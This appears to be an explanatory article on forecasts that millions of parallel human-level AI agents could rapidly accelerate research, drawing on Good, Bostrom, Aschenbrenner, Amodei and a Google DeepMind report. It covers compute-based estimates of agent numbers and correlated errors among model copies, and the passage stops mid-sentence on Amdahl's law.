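# Many human-level AI agents working in parallel, and how far AI is from one

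## The scenario, its argument and its terms

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) share one scenario. A company trains an AI system that does research about as well as a human researcher. Because the system is software, the company can run thousands or millions of copies at the same time. A field that employed a few hundred specialists then has a workforce the size of a city or a country, and discoveries that would have taken decades might take years. The effect could be largest in AI research, because the copies would be working on their own successors.

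Human expertise grows much more slowly, because a university needs years to train each physicist. An AI developer needs to train a system only once and can then add as many workers as it has the computing power to run.

How much faster research would go is a separate question from how close anyone is to building the first such system. People who agree on one often disagree on the other.

### Models, instances and agents

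A *model* is the very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training produces. The parameters determine how a program turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In most current systems they stay fixed after training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. When many people use the same chatbot at once, each uses a separate instance. The instances have the same parameters and differ only in the text they are processing.

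An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. For example, a program is an agent if it reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries another fix when they fail. A program that only answers one question about the bug is not an agent in this sense.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that an operator can copy an agent's memory along with its code. A thousand new instances could then start with everything one instance had learned on a job. The operator can also pause an instance and resume it later, or run it faster on better hardware. These advantages over human workers grow as computers improve.

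*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations, one data centre can do what three did before, so its effective compute has tripled without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. In the scenario, effective compute limits both how capable a model a company can train and how many instances of it the company can run.

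Two more terms describe levels of ability. *AGI*, or human-level artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, though some writers require much greater ability. *ASI*, or artificial superintelligence, means a system, or a group of instances, that outperforms large organisations of human experts in almost every field. Both definitions follow Genewein and colleagues, who compare ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, they could in principle build an ASI first and let it solve the problem.

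Genewein and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold so that it would not depend on whether a million instances of one model count as a single system or as many.

The scenario's agents are as good as trained researchers, which puts them somewhere in the wide range between AGI in this sense and ASI. The median human has never done research and could not start work in a machine-learning laboratory tomorrow. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are, which would narrow the gap between AGI and the scenario's agents but not close it.

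### The argument in five premises

The case for the scenario breaks down as follows:

1. Very many human-level agents could run at the same time.
2. A group of them would achieve much more than one member.
3. Research speeds up when more researchers work on it.
4. Nothing else holds research back.
5. A human-level agent is attainable soon.

If all five are true, research will soon go far faster than it ever has.

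Premises 1 to 4 concern the value of many agents, and premise 5 concerns the distance to one. A person can accept either part and reject the other. Someone may think that human-level agents are decades away and still expect an upheaval when they arrive. Someone else may expect them within three years and think that slow experiments and slower institutions will absorb most of the benefit. Genewein and colleagues leave room for that second view when they allow that AGI might prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. (The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.)

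Evidence for one part is therefore only weak evidence for the other. If a model proves a hard theorem, that is a reason to think the first human-level agent is closer, but little reason to think a million such agents would cure cancer quickly.

The premise about groups can be true even if the premise about research speed is false, because the first is about cooperation on one task and the second is about how a whole field's output responds to its headcount. For example, a hundred agents might solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, while a field that already has a hundred thousand researchers gains almost nothing from another thousand.

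Premise 4 is the hardest to defend as worded. The scenario's best-known advocates instead hold that other limits would slow research by less than the extra agents would speed it up. This makes the conclusion a matter of degree. Research would count as accelerated whether it ran twice as fast or a hundred times as fast, but the effects on the world would be very different.

None of the five premises requires the agents to improve themselves. If they work on AI, their results could make the next agents better and cheaper to run, which would strengthen premise 1 and bring more capable systems sooner. This feedback makes the scenario more dramatic, but a million agents working on batteries or vaccines could still matter a great deal without it.

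### From one machine to a country of them

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Shortened quotations tend to drop this condition, which appears in the fuller text on the reading site Bookmate.

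Good's argument requires only one machine, not many, because he defines that machine as already surpassing every person intellectually.

Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed forecasts, quotes Good's view that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. His mistake is a reason for caution about premise 5, but it doesn't affect the rest of his argument, which concerns what such a machine would do if somebody built it. He also thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but developers have since got much further by training larger models on more data.

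The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Good's argument to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. One of the three forms he described is a large, well-organised group of minds, none of which is superintelligent on its own.

Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner built his argument around many AIs working in parallel. OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he responded by founding an investment fund for AGI and publishing a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. Its second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's passage and adds figures, which Good did not give. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computers of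 about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, at a time when a leading laboratory employed a few hundred.

His version requires AI to automate only one job, that of the AI researcher. He considered the job fairly simple in outline: read the literature, think of an idea, write an experiment to test it, interpret the result and repeat. All of it happens on a computer, so AI doesn't have to be able to do robotics or biology lab work first.

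Aschenbrenner estimated that roughly a million times the research effort would speed up progress in algorithms only tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. He named the computing power available for experiments as the most important obstacle, because the automated researchers would have no more of it than the humans they replaced. The tenfold figure is a judgement. To support it, he argued that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, and he cited colleagues at AI laboratories who thought that careful preparation alone could save a good deal of computing power on most projects.

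The scenario's best-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and used "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of instances at ten to a hundred times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular kinds of work.

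Amodei thought two extreme predictions were wrong. The first was that such a country would transform the world within days. He replied that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the people in charge are. The second was that it would add very little, because data and social institutions already limit the rate of progress. He replied that he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make progress much faster. He proposed treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, and asking how much one more unit of it helps when something else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots.

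In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which was about the dangers of powerful AI, whereas the 2024 essay had described its benefits. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider them as a national security adviser would. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems might be only one to two years away, though he also wrote that they could take considerably longer.

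These writers multiply agents of different ability. Aschenbrenner's basic unit is an excellent AI researcher, Amodei's is more capable than any living scientist, and Genewein and colleagues start from a median human. Anyone persuaded by Amodei's "country of geniuses" has already assumed a great deal about what each AI can do before considering how many there are. The more capable each AI has to be, the harder it is to defend the premise that the first one will arrive soon.

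### Google DeepMind's assessment

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and revised in November, is the fullest recent statement of the scenario. Genewein and colleagues ask what could happen after AGI, rather than when it will arrive. They describe four routes to ASI that could all be open at once: more computing power, larger models and more data; new kinds of algorithm; groups of agents that work together; and AI systems that speed up AI research.

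Genewein and colleagues also list obstacles. Developers could run short of good training data, money or energy. Research could keep getting harder, and current methods might be unable to form new concepts. Nobody yet has a practical test for general ability beyond the human range, and without one developers could not tell whether a change had improved a system. Governments or the public might also decide to slow the work down. For each obstacle, they name something that could offset it, and they treat the balance between the obstacles and these offsetting factors as an open research question.

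They begin their overall judgement by supposing that individual models stop improving at about human level. Effective compute could still keep growing, so operators could run more instances each year, or faster ones, and organise them into something like companies or markets. The group could then become more capable even if its individual members did not. For progress to halt at exactly human level, several of the obstacles would have to be absolute barriers.

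Genewein and colleagues therefore think two other outcomes are more likely. Progress may level off before AGI, or at least before AI systems gain much from working in groups, or it may continue fairly smoothly from AGI to what they call weak ASI. They have low confidence in this judgement, which assumes that AI systems do not dramatically accelerate AI research. They say nobody can rule out such an acceleration, which would make the move from AGI to weak ASI much quicker. They also say it is not easy to dismiss the possibility of reaching ASI within the next decade or two.

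The argument depends heavily on premises 1 and 2. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of human-level systems would likely be superhuman, at least in a quantitative sense. But they say it is unknown how much more intelligent a group of near-identical copies can become than its members. If the gain is small, a long halt near human level becomes easier to imagine.

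## How many AI agents could run at once

The number of agents a company can run is its computing power divided by the computing power that one agent needs. Both change every year, so testing the first premise requires a starting number of agents and a growth rate. Published growth rates differ so much that the same starting number can grow to the population of a small city or to more than the population of the world.

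### How fast the number could grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying three factors. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year as hardware improves. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They think the true rate could be much higher or lower, though 10 is at the low end of published estimates.

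The June version of their report describes a scenario in which the first AGI is so expensive that the world can run only 1,000 instances, and models then stop improving while effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. There would be 10,000 instances after one year and 100 million after five.

The introduction to the November version no longer has this example. The November version does include a cost calculation, in which the same work becomes four times cheaper every year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The factor of four is roughly the growth rate without investment (1.5 × 3 = 4.5). Investment is excluded because higher spending buys more agents but doesn't make each one cheaper. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget could go from 1,000 instances to about a million in five years, which is a hundredth of the number in the June example.

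The June example also assumes that the threefold factor applies to running models, though it comes largely from studies of how much computing it takes to train a model to a given score. Reducing the computing needed for training doesn't necessarily reduce the computing needed to run the finished model. But the cost of running models seems to have fallen even faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money behind AI, found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

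William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), whom Genewein and colleagues cite for a higher growth rate, estimate that the AI population grows about 25-fold a year. The number of chips isn't growing nearly that fast, so most of the growth has to come from better software. The figure isn't outlandish. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, and using that instead of threefold in their own calculation gives yearly growth of 22.5-fold.

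Other estimates leave out algorithms. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of hardware performance. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li expects the pace to slow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published six months earlier, estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

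The table applies each rate to the June example's 1,000 instances.

| Yearly growth | Estimate | What it counts | Instances after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Li | Raw computing power of chips | 119,000 |
| 3.4 | Epoch AI | Capacity of chips to run one fixed model | 454,000 |
| 4.6 | Li | Capacity of chips to run agents | 2.1 million |
| 10 | Genewein and colleagues | Chips, spending and algorithms | 100 million |
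| 25 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI population, including software gains | 9.8 billion |

The lower rates are compatible with the higher ones. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, Li's 4.6-fold yearly growth becomes almost 14-fold, which is more than Genewein and colleagues assume. The disagreement is about software, which is harder to measure than chip sales. Over five years, a modest difference in the yearly rate compounds into a huge difference in the number of agents.

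### Why one cluster can run so many

A developer that has just trained a large model already owns enough chips to run many copies of it. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Producing one token takes about two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter in use. Training on one token takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

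Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. Its cluster would process about 3.9 million tokens a second during training. With the same number of calculations, it could generate three times as many tokens, or 11.6 million a second. If each agent generates 30 tokens a second, that is enough for nearly 400,000 agents.

The size of the model doesn't affect the result of this calculation. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much computing to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a cluster ten times as powerful. Advocates of the scenario therefore expect large numbers of agents even if the first human-level agent is a very large model.

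In practice, the limit is often how fast chips can read memory, rather than how fast they can calculate. For every token, they must fetch the model's parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6, an open model, has a trillion parameters, which fill 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GB200 chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read them once. Doing this for a single user would be very wasteful, but one reading can serve hundreds of users at once, so operators process requests in large batches.

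Under Epoch AI's formulas, a rack serving one user would generate at most about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, each would still get about 770 tokens a second, and the rack's total output would be almost 600 times as high. Real racks are slower. After comparing its model with 111 test runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's total output by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second.

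### More copies or faster ones

An operator can also use computing power to run instances faster. In the June example, the computing power for 100 million instances could instead run 1 million instances a hundred times faster. Genewein and colleagues add that instances could "think" for longer before they answer.

On present hardware, reducing the number of users doesn't always speed up the rest in proportion. In Epoch AI's example, a rack with more than about 870 users has no spare computing power, so doubling the number of users halves each user's speed. Below that number, memory is the limit, and removing users does little for those who remain. Going from 870 users to one makes that user only 50% faster and loses nearly all the rack's output.

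Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which limits a rack to 200 steps a second however few users it has. Operators can get more than one token from a step by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all together. This roughly triples the rate at which a batch of a given size produces tokens. Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept. An agent a hundred times faster would need 3,500, which is still far faster than a trillion-parameter model could run on these racks.

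Smaller models can run faster, and newer chips can produce more output from the same power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) announced a plan to test gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, at 2,000 tokens a second. NVIDIA has measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, as from its current chips when each user gets 160 tokens a second. This result is preliminary and comes from the manufacturer, but it applies to the kind of fast service that is now expensive.

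Even at a slow 30 tokens a second, an agent writes more than 20 English words a second, about nine times the speed of ordinary speech. But it may write a lot of reasoning for each useful result, so it won't necessarily do nine times as much work as a person.

### From one data centre to a number of agents

AA-AgentPerf measures how many AI agents a set of chips can run at once. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software. The test replays these sessions on the chips and adds simulated agents until the service becomes too slow. According to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, requests average about 27,000 tokens, and the simulated agents pause for around a second when they use a tool, as real ones do.

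NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip, or 61,400 per megawatt, for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent writes at least 30 tokens a second on three-quarters of its requests. The older H200 chip supports only 1.4 agents, or 2,600 per megawatt. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because NVIDIA configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system. The 30-token speed is approximate, because Artificial Analysis listed its slowest tier at launch as 20 tokens a second.

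One of the largest AI data centres, built for Anthropic by Amazon at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An estimate for a site of that size needs four assumptions:

1. The site has 1,100 megawatts and contains only GB300 chips.
2. About 40% of the power, or 440 megawatts, reaches the chips and their memory. The rest runs other equipment and cooling, which the benchmark leaves out. The 40% is a guess.
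3. Every chip runs agents, and none trains models or runs experiments.
4. Each agent costs as much to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro does in the benchmark.

The result is 440 × 61,400, or about 27 million agents. With H200 chips it would be 1.1 million. A check by a different route gives a similar answer: 700,000 H100 equivalents at 1.4 agents each come to 980,000. (The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory.)

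The fourth assumption is the weakest, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is not a human-level researcher and nobody knows how much computing power one would need. If it needed a hundred times as much as V4 Pro, the site could run 270,000, or 135,000 if the owner kept half the chips for other work. Those 135,000 could work all 168 hours of the week, matching the hours of 567,000 people working 40-hour weeks. With H200 chips and the same two reductions, the number falls to about 5,700. That is still many times the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner counted at a leading laboratory.

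Estimates for the whole world are larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need. They calculated that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit at nearly 2 billion. Li and Bye's estimate for the most capable models is in line with Aschenbrenner's 100 million for about 2027, but he was counting the equivalent of human researchers, while they counted agents with the abilities of current models.

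Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that one company's chips could support tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. So the number of agents is no longer hypothetical in the way it was when Good wrote, and the uncertainty is now about what each agent can do and what a more capable agent would cost.

### What could keep the number down

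More capable models may cost more to run, a caveat Genewein and colleagues attach to their cost calculation. Developers often improve results by letting a model reason longer, which uses more tokens per answer, so the first human-level agent could cost far more to run than any agent in the benchmark. But the extra cost would delay running many agents at once rather than prevent it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase in cost per agent would delay reaching a given number of agents by two years. At Li's hardware-only growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the delay would be three years.

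The most expensive models may always be expensive, but the premise requires only agents at one fixed level of ability, and the cost of a fixed level has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's range of 9-fold to 900-fold partly supports this reply, though a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may not match it on every other task.

Agents also have to share chips with training, experiments and customer use. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. A shortage is therefore probably close, especially for the long requests that agents make. It would raise the price of agents, and would affect who gets them more than how many the world can run. A laboratory could still reserve chips for its own research by giving up sales. If half the chips went to other uses, the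 number of agents would only halve, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Memory is a more serious limit because it affects agents more than ordinary chatbots, since agents build up a lot of text as they work. A chip stores data on all the text each user has supplied and must read it again for every new token. Users can't share this data as they can the model's parameters. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second at 128,000 tokens per request. At 35 tokens a second per user, the number of simultaneous users would fall from about 570 million to 14 million.

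Chipmakers have responded to the memory problem. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed. Newer chips have improved so much in these respects that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li and Bye's estimate is also hard to dispute on the grounds of limited memory, since they derived it from the supply of memory.

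Investment accounts for much of the growth and may be its least secure source. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Growth in newly added computing capacity has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of the biggest buyers are still increasing their spending, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

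If spending stayed level, companies would still add chips every year, and the chips would still improve. Genewein and colleagues think that making models cheaper to train and run may be enough to keep effective compute growing exponentially for another decade, even if investment slows. Hardware and algorithms alone would increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, turning their 1,000 instances into about 1.8 million in five years. This may be too optimistic, because laboratories find many of their better algorithms by running experiments on the chips that investment pays for, so less money could slow progress in algorithms too.

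## What a group of copies can do that one agent cannot

The second premise is that a group of human-level agents would achieve much more than one of them. Human organisations are a precedent, since a company can design every part of a smartphone and no single person could. But as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, companies have this advantage only on work that splits into pieces small enough for one person. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the kind of work and on how a group of copies differs from a team of people.

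### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and can also do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

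A million copies of a human-level agent might qualify as a collective superintelligence. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares numbers with speed by imagining a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Grace concluded that a fast mind could generally do whatever a comparable group could, without the overhead of communication. The exception she could think of was that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches.

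Current AI agents are another exception, because language models struggle to keep track of very long texts. An agent that does five unrelated jobs in a row carries the text of the first four into the fifth, while five copies can each start with only what their own job requires. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives this and the time saved as reasons to expect more groups of agents.

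Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough group might invent a quality superintelligence. The differences between the forms therefore matter less in the long run, but until the group succeeds, it must rely on its present members.

### What copies have that human groups lack

An operator can start copies with the same skills and memories, and can stop and restart them at will. Copies can also share what they learn more directly than people can. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can pool the adjustments that training makes to their parameters, so that every copy learns from what each has done. In most current systems the parameters stay fixed once training ends, so after that copies have to share experience through written notes and records. Genewein and colleagues add that records of another agent's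 actions don't always contain enough information for learning to make good decisions.

Communication is faster too, since today's models can read several books in seconds. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with the same parameters and background information. They can exchange code and experimental records without years of education. He also presumes they would not leave to found a competitor.

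These advantages make a group cheaper to train and easier to run, but they don't by themselves give it an ability that none of its members has.

### Central direction and markets

A group also needs a way to decide who does what. Human organisations have layers of managers partly because one person cannot talk to thousands of others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI groups could manage with fewer layers, since an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Alternatively, specialised agents could form a market, bidding for work and responding to prices, so no agent would have to understand the whole project. Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to arise in different situations.

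Central direction has limits even for machines. If a million agents each sent a daily report of 500 tokens, the director would receive 500 million tokens a day. That is more than 18,000 times the size of the average request in Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents. The director could run copies of itself to read the reports, but those copies would have to agree on a plan, which would bring back some of the management that central direction was supposed to remove.

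A market avoids this problem, but traders gain most when they are good at different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the "specialists" are one general model with different instructions. These groups often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from differences in skill. Further training could produce genuine specialists, and a developer could then make enough copies of each to meet demand.

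Epoch AI expects developers to stop assigning fixed roles by hand. They would instead train models to decide how many copies to start, how to divide a task and what to do when two copies get in each other's way, for example by editing the same program. Even so, it expects large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared information. It believes most economically relevant tasks are like this, but calls the actual proportion an open problem. (Experiments on team performance, which a later section covers, give some idea of how much the task matters.)

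### Would a million median-level agents be superintelligent?

Google DeepMind's threshold for ASI is a fairly definite test of what a group of copies can do: it must outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. A million agents would easily have enough hours. If there are 30,000 experts, they put in 300,000 person-years over the ten years. A million agents working all 168 hours of the week would match the hours of 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks, so in one year they would put in 14 times as many hours as the experts did in ten.

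Expertise is the harder requirement. A million people of median ability without special training could not design a jet engine by splitting up the work, because most of the parts would still require an engineer. The agents might overcome this if one could learn engineering and the operator then copied it. But the group would then consist of experts, and Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level on a broad set of tasks between AGI and ASI.

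They are more confident about a larger and faster group. If millions or billions of human-level instances each ran orders of magnitude faster than the first ones, they think it would be hard to deny that the group had gone from AGI to ASI. Elsewhere in the report, they leave open whether groups could handle most research and development tasks or only a fairly narrow set. Their definition of ASI requires superiority on virtually all tasks, so a group that excelled only at work it could divide would not qualify, however large it was.

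A group of copies can speed up even a proof that needs one long chain of thought, but only up to a point. If a proof has 200 steps that must be completed in order, and each one-hour attempt at a step has a 1 in 50 chance of success, a single agent would need about 10,000 hours. If success is easy to recognise, a thousand agents making independent attempts would almost certainly complete each step within an hour, and so finish in about 200 hours. A million agents would also need 200 hours. Finishing sooner would require faster agents. A group working at ten times the speed would take 20 hours.

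In this example, extra copies help only by making attempts at the same time that a single agent would make one after another. They can't shorten the chain of steps, and they don't help if no copy can do one of the steps, which is where a quality superintelligence would have the advantage. Real proofs are often easier to divide, because mathematicians can sometimes guess the intermediate results they will need and prove them in any order. But someone still has to guess the right results, and the thousand attempts help only if they differ.

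### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game against anyone who wanted to take part. After each of his moves, the public had 24 hours to vote on a reply, and the World team played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51% of the World team voted to resign.

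The game was much closer than the players' abilities suggested. Kasparov said he often could not tell who was winning. Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* credits the team's organisation. An earlier World team had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former champion, so having many voters was not enough. The team that faced Kasparov had Irina Krush, a 15-year-old and one of four advisers appointed by Microsoft. She collected the best analysis from the public forum and from stronger players, and published it as a tree of possible moves and replies, so others did not have to re-examine moves that had already been refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

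Nielsen concluded that the team had played better than any of its members could have alone. But a chess player who commented on the essay thought that Krush and a few grandmasters had done the important work while everyone else followed their advice. He also pointed out that a day per move narrows the gap between players, because they can consult books and try out moves on a board. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and that Krush had brought them together.

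On either account, the team succeeded because a few people identified the best ideas and the voters adopted them. Just counting opinions would have worked poorly, since on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. The game is good evidence that organisation can make a group perform better than its members, though this group still lost to one exceptional player, who could also read its discussions during the game.

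Kasparov's game against the World is weaker evidence about copies. The World team could draw on grandmasters such as Alexander Khalifman and on thousands of people who had each studied different games. A million copies of one median player would include no one as strong as Khalifman for someone like Krush to find.

### Copies share their errors

Groups of people often make better judgements than individuals because their mistakes partly cancel out. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more often than wrong, and they vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Copies of one model don't vote independently, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

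The cost of this is easy to calculate. Suppose *n* judges each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance *v*, a measure of how widely they spread. The correlation between any two judges' errors is *c*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. For *m* independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

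*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

The group is equivalent to *n* independent judges if *c* is 0 and to only one if *c* is 1. For values in between, *m* approaches 1/*c* as the group grows. At a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to about 5.3 independent judges, a hundred to about 9.2, and a million to about 10.

Measured correlations are much higher than 0.1. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven language models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and repeated each judgement ten times. On the main set of questions, the correlation between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models were fairly small and did one kind of task, but the correlation had no apparent relation to a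 model's size.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. On this and two similar tests, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison may favour the human panels, because a majority of 100 people also decided which answers counted as correct.

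*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found correlations of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

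The formula applies to averaging judgements, not to dividing up work. If a million copies each proofread a different page, they get through a million times as many pages as one copy would in the same time, however similar the copies are. They may all overlook the same kind of mistake, and a second copy checking the first will probably overlook it too.

When a group searches for an answer, only one member needs to find it, provided that somebody can recognise it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a reliable checker could have raised the group's score to nearly that level. The test was multiple choice, so lucky guesses may have inflated the 98.4%.

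### An Einstein and a Bohr

Research involves all three activities. Copies can divide up experiments and search for proofs, but they also have to judge which ideas deserve the effort, and there their similarity could be costly. Trammell argues that even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their shared biases would hold them back. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward sooner than a hundred Einsteins would have. (Albert Einstein helped to found the theory but never accepted the interpretation that Niels Bohr defended.)

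Trammell considers this limitation of current systems severe but not permanent. Artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. He expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human teams of the same size, given enough investment in further training and in systems that keep learning from their own experience.

Simpler methods have not worked well so far. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. But Kohli did not train any models to differ, as Trammell proposes, so these results don't refute his proposal.

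A very large group could match a hundred independent judges only if the correlation between its members' errors were 0.01 or less, which is far below any found in these studies. A research group might need far fewer than a hundred independent members. Trammell's example requires only one Bohr, and a developer that managed to train even a handful of models with different approaches could run as many copies of each as it liked.

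## How research progress depends on the number of researchers

Almost everyone agrees that a field moves faster when more people work on it. The dispute over premise 3 is about how much faster it would move if its workforce grew a thousandfold within a few years. Economists have tried to estimate this from workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, so every forecast in this area extrapolates far beyond the data.

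### Work that has to happen in sequence

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on computers with several processors, and it applies equally to people. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can speed the job up by a factor of

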